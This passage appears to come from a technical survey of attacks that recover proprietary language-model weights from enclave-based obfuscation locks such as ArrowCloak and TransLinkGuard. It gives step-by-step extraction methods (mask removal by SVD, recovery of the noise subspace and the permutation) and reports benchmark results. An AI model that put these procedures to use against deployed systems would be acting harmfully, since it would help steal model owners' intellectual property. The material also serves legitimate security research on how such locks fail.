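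ArrowMatch, the attack that Wang and colleagues built on direction matching, works directly on shuffled and rescaled weights. It pairs each locked vector with the nearest public one, estimates the multipliers from the lengths, and fine-tunes the result on a small number of the victim model's answers, again less than 1% of the training data. They tested it against five locks, including ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, using BERT, a vision transformer and two sizes of GPT-2, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters. The matching was more than 98% accurate, and the stolen models averaged 1.67 times the accuracy of copies made without seeing the weights, compared with 1.70 times for a model with no lock.

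### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions too. The owner adds up the layer's weight vectors with secret coefficients to make a mask, *v* = *k*₁*w*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*w*ₙ. Each vector *w*ᵢ then gets its own secret multipliers, *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, and becomes

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*.

Finally, the owner shuffles the vectors. For an input *x*, the GPU returns *p*ᵢ(*x* · *w*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ(*x* · *v*). The enclave calculates *x* · *v* once, subtracts *q*ᵢ(*x* · *v*) from each output and divides the result by *p*ᵢ. The enclave does little computation because every vector has the same mask.

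ArrowMatch did only 10% better against ArrowCloak than an attack on a model held entirely in the enclave. On a processor with Intel's SGX enclave, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as the whole-enclave version. Wang and colleagues argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that much modern cryptography depends on. The problem is to find a hidden matrix *S*, given *A* and *B* = *A*ᵀ*S* + *E* modulo a prime, where *E* contains small random errors. In their version, *B* is the public model, *A* comes from the locked weights, and *E* is the change made by fine-tuning.

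Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that this argument fails. A security proof has to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, but Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak to look like an LWE problem. The rewriting also contains an arithmetic mistake. It multiplies every matrix by the same factor to turn the weights into whole numbers, which scales the product *A*ᵀ*S* by the square of that factor but *B* only by the factor itself. LWE also requires *A* to be uniformly random and independent of *E*, whereas here both depend on the owner's weights.

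Besides having a faulty proof, the lock was easy to break. Suppose a private vector is (3, 4, 1) and the mask is (0, 0, 50). Multiplying the vector by 2 and the mask by 3, then adding them, gives the locked vector (6, 8, 152). It points almost entirely along the mask, and its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.26. But an attacker who ignores the third coordinate gets (6, 8), which points in the same direction as (3, 4).

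In a real layer, the mask can point in any direction, and the attacker has to find that direction. The ArrowRevelio attack by Liu and colleagues finds it using only the locked weights and the public model.

1. Subtract the average of the locked vectors from each of them, then find the direction in which they vary most. This is a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition. The mask contains a share of every vector in the layer, so it is much larger than any one of them and dominates the result. Call this direction *u*, with length 1.
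2. Remove that direction from every locked and public vector by replacing *w* with *w* − (*u* · *w*)*u*. The term *q*ᵢ*v* disappears, and only a multiple of what remains of *w*ᵢ is left.
3. Match the remaining directions by cosine similarity, requiring each public vector to have exactly one partner.
4. For each pair, find the multiplier *p* and mask amount *b* that bring *p* times the public vector plus *bu* closest to the locked vector. Then subtract *bu* from the locked vector and divide by *p*.

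The last step uses the public weights only to estimate two numbers, so the recovered vector keeps the owner's fine-tuning.

The lock adds the matrix *vq*ᵀ to the weights. Every column of *vq*ᵀ is a multiple of *v*, so the matrix has rank 1, even after its columns are shuffled. In BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer, the estimated direction was always within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

Liu and colleagues attacked six fine-tuned models, including two image generators, and put at least 99.92% of the vectors back in their correct places. These are the results for the three classifiers.

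| Model and task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds and, unlike ArrowMatch, needed no queries or training data. The attack recovered the image generators less exactly. In the examples shown for one generator, the recovered model drew the right subject but got details such as accessories and backgrounds wrong.

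The attack needs the right public model. When Liu and colleagues used an independently trained version of GPT-2, they placed only 0.09% of the vectors correctly, and the recovered model was 51.83% accurate on a task with two possible answers. An owner who trains from scratch and keeps the starting weights private should therefore be safe from this attack. Someone who fine-tunes a public model cannot rely on hiding which one they used, because an attacker can test several and the right one gives much clearer matches.

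An owner could try to repair ArrowCloak by using *r* different masks instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT. The last column of the table gives the enclave's work on the correction as a share of the work needed to run all the protected multiplications itself.

| Number of masks | Vectors placed correctly | Same answer as the original | Enclave's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
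| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 masks, the stolen model is no better than guessing, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

### Noise from a short list

The February 2026 attack by Saini, Jiang and Liu works without a public model. It exploits the noise that hides the permutation ρ in a layer like TransLinkGuard's.

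To remove the noise, the enclave has to know *mW*₂, and calculating it from scratch is the same size of job as the multiplication it gave to the GPU. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, *W*₂ takes up 224 MB in the enclave's number format, and the calculation takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer. With 32 layers, that is over two seconds for each token. The obvious shortcut is to prepare a short list of noise vectors, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, together with their products *n*₁*W*₂ to *n*ₖ*W*₂. For every query, the enclave draws new random coefficients and mixes the vectors:

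*m* = α₁*n*₁ + … + αₖ*n*ₖ.

Combining the stored products in the same way gives *mW*₂. With ten vectors, the memory falls to 0.7 MB and the time to 0.23 milliseconds per layer. In a test with a 128-token prompt, the first word of the answer appeared after 3.6 seconds instead of 187.

The noise is different every time, but it always lies in the same small subspace of at most *k* dimensions. The attacker controls everything outside the enclave, so he can send the enclave any vector in place of *a*.

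1. Send a vector of zeros slightly more than *k* times. The enclave adds noise and shuffles, so each reply is pure shuffled noise. Together the replies span the whole noise subspace.
2. Calculate an orthonormal basis for that subspace, write it as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and form *C* = *I* − *QQ*ᵀ. Multiplying any vector by *C* removes the noise from it.
3. Send a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. Multiply the reply by *C*. The result equals one of the columns of *C*, and the number of that column is the position to which ρ moves the first value.
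4. Do the same for every other position.

For example, suppose a layer has three values and a single noise vector, and the replies to the zero vector are all multiples of (1, 1, 1). *C* then subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. The attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (5, 5, 6). Subtracting the average, 16/3, removes the noise and leaves (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), which is the third column of *C*. The permutation therefore moves the first value to the third position.

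Once the attacker knows ρ, he can put *W*₂ in order and then find the later layers' permutations one by one in a similar way. The table shows how long a single-threaded program took to recover ρ for one layer with ten noise vectors.

| Model | Queries | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 |

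At this rate, the 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the largest about nine days. Either is little work compared with training such a model. The reconstructed 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the locked version.

A longer list of noise vectors only delays the attack, since the attack time grows in proportion to *k*, and a 128 MB enclave has room for at most 56 vectors per layer of the smallest model. Mixing a random selection from the list each time doesn't help either. The attacks ran on simulations of TransLinkGuard's protocol with a fixed noise list. Saini and colleagues argue that the design would need such a list for large models, but the attacks don't show that every version of TransLinkGuard uses one.

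Saini and colleagues treat fresh noise for every query as secure but too slow. If the layer works as they describe, fresh noise would not be enough. The GPU holds *a* in plain form and later receives the layer's output in the next layer's order. An attacker could set *a* to a vector with a single 1, set *h* to zero, and let the GPU and the enclave run as normal. Because the enclave removes the noise, the output would be one row of *W*₂, already arranged for the next layer. The attacker could repeat this for every row, then do the same with *h* to learn how the order changes between layers. To prevent this, the enclave would have to hide the values that enter and leave it, as ShadowNet's does by running the activation functions itself, but that would give it more work to do.

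### What these locks can and cannot secure

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, looked for the limits of the whole approach. They showed that the weight changes in seven published locks combine at most four operations. A lock can change a few scattered weights (*S*), add a low-rank mask (*L*), rescale the vectors (*D*) or shuffle them (Π). Any combination that the enclave can undo cheaply, in whatever order the owner applies the steps, simplifies to

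(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.

For example, shuffling and then rescaling is the same as rescaling by different numbers and then shuffling. Adding more layers of the same operations therefore still gives the same formula, so an attack on that formula covers all seven locks.

All four operations leave the directions of the weight vectors largely exposed. Rescaling and shuffling don't change a vector's direction, and altering a few entries barely changes the direction of a long one. A low-rank mask affects only a few dimensions, so the rest of each vector is still visible. Zhou and colleagues used this in an attack called Collapse. It exploits regular key changes by the owner, which give the attacker several locked copies of the same weights.

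Collapse first works out which vectors in two copies correspond. If the attacker picks the same 80 vectors from both copies, and each copy has a mask of rank 2, the 160 vectors span only 84 dimensions. If one vector doesn't match, they span 85. The attacker can therefore align the copies without knowing either key, by swapping vectors and checking how many dimensions they span. The attacker then compares four aligned copies to find and remove their masks, matches the result to the public model, and fine-tunes it on at most 1% of the task data.

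The test covered BERT, a vision transformer and two Qwen language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are averages over ten combinations of model and task.

| Lock | Fine-tuning the locked weights | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four operations together | 39.7% | 90.0% |

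Fine-tuning the public model on the same data gave 62.5%, and a thief with the unlocked weights reached 91.1%. The middle column helps explain why the designers thought their locks were safe, but as in the CoreLocker tests, the fine-tuning attack was too weak to show that they were.

Changing the key more often can weaken these locks, because each new key gives the attacker another partial view of the same weights. In a cipher, by contrast, a new key limits the damage if an old one is compromised.

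Zhou and colleagues then added two operations that mix weight vectors with each other, one for the columns of the matrix and one for the rows. In the version they tested, each operation combines vectors in pairs, which the enclave can still undo with little computation. Collapse averaged only 62.2% against this lock, about the same as ignoring the locked weights. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds to run, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

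They don't claim that the new lock is secure, because they tested it only against Collapse, which they had built for the older operations. The average also hides some leakage. With the smaller Qwen model, Collapse reached 66.9% on film reviews, compared with 51.2% for the public model alone. An attack designed for the new lock might do much better. The mixing adds only a few secret numbers per vector, and the public model gives the attacker an approximate value for every weight, so he has far more equations than unknowns.

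A mask can hide the weights completely if every entry is random and independent. But to remove such a mask *R*, the enclave has to multiply the input by *R*, which takes as long as multiplying by the original weights. GroupCover is a compromise between security and speed. It mixes larger groups of vectors, which requires more computation in the enclave, but it groups similar vectors, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the public model could help an attacker guess the groups. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, similarly divides the field into slow schemes that offer guarantees and fast ones that are insecure, and proposes a design meant to be both fast and secure.

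### Running the whole model on a confidential GPU

Newer GPUs can act as enclaves, so a model's owner can run the whole model on one without shuffling any weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), this adds less than 7% to the running time of most language-model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. Most of the added time comes from encrypting the data that passes between the main processor and the GPU. LoRO takes 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model, and the locked Llama model that Saini and colleagues attacked ran at less than a tenth of its normal speed. If customers use recent data-centre hardware, the confidential GPU is both faster and better protected against the attacks in this section, because the device's owner never sees any weights. Mature support is still largely limited to NVIDIA's server chips, so this approach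 does not help on a phone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists several providers that already offer the service, but warns that such enclaves are not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. One attack, TEE.Fail, taps the wires between processor and memory and exploits the way identical data produces identical encrypted data. A customer who keeps the machine on his own premises could try the same, so the model's owner still has to trust whoever houses the hardware.
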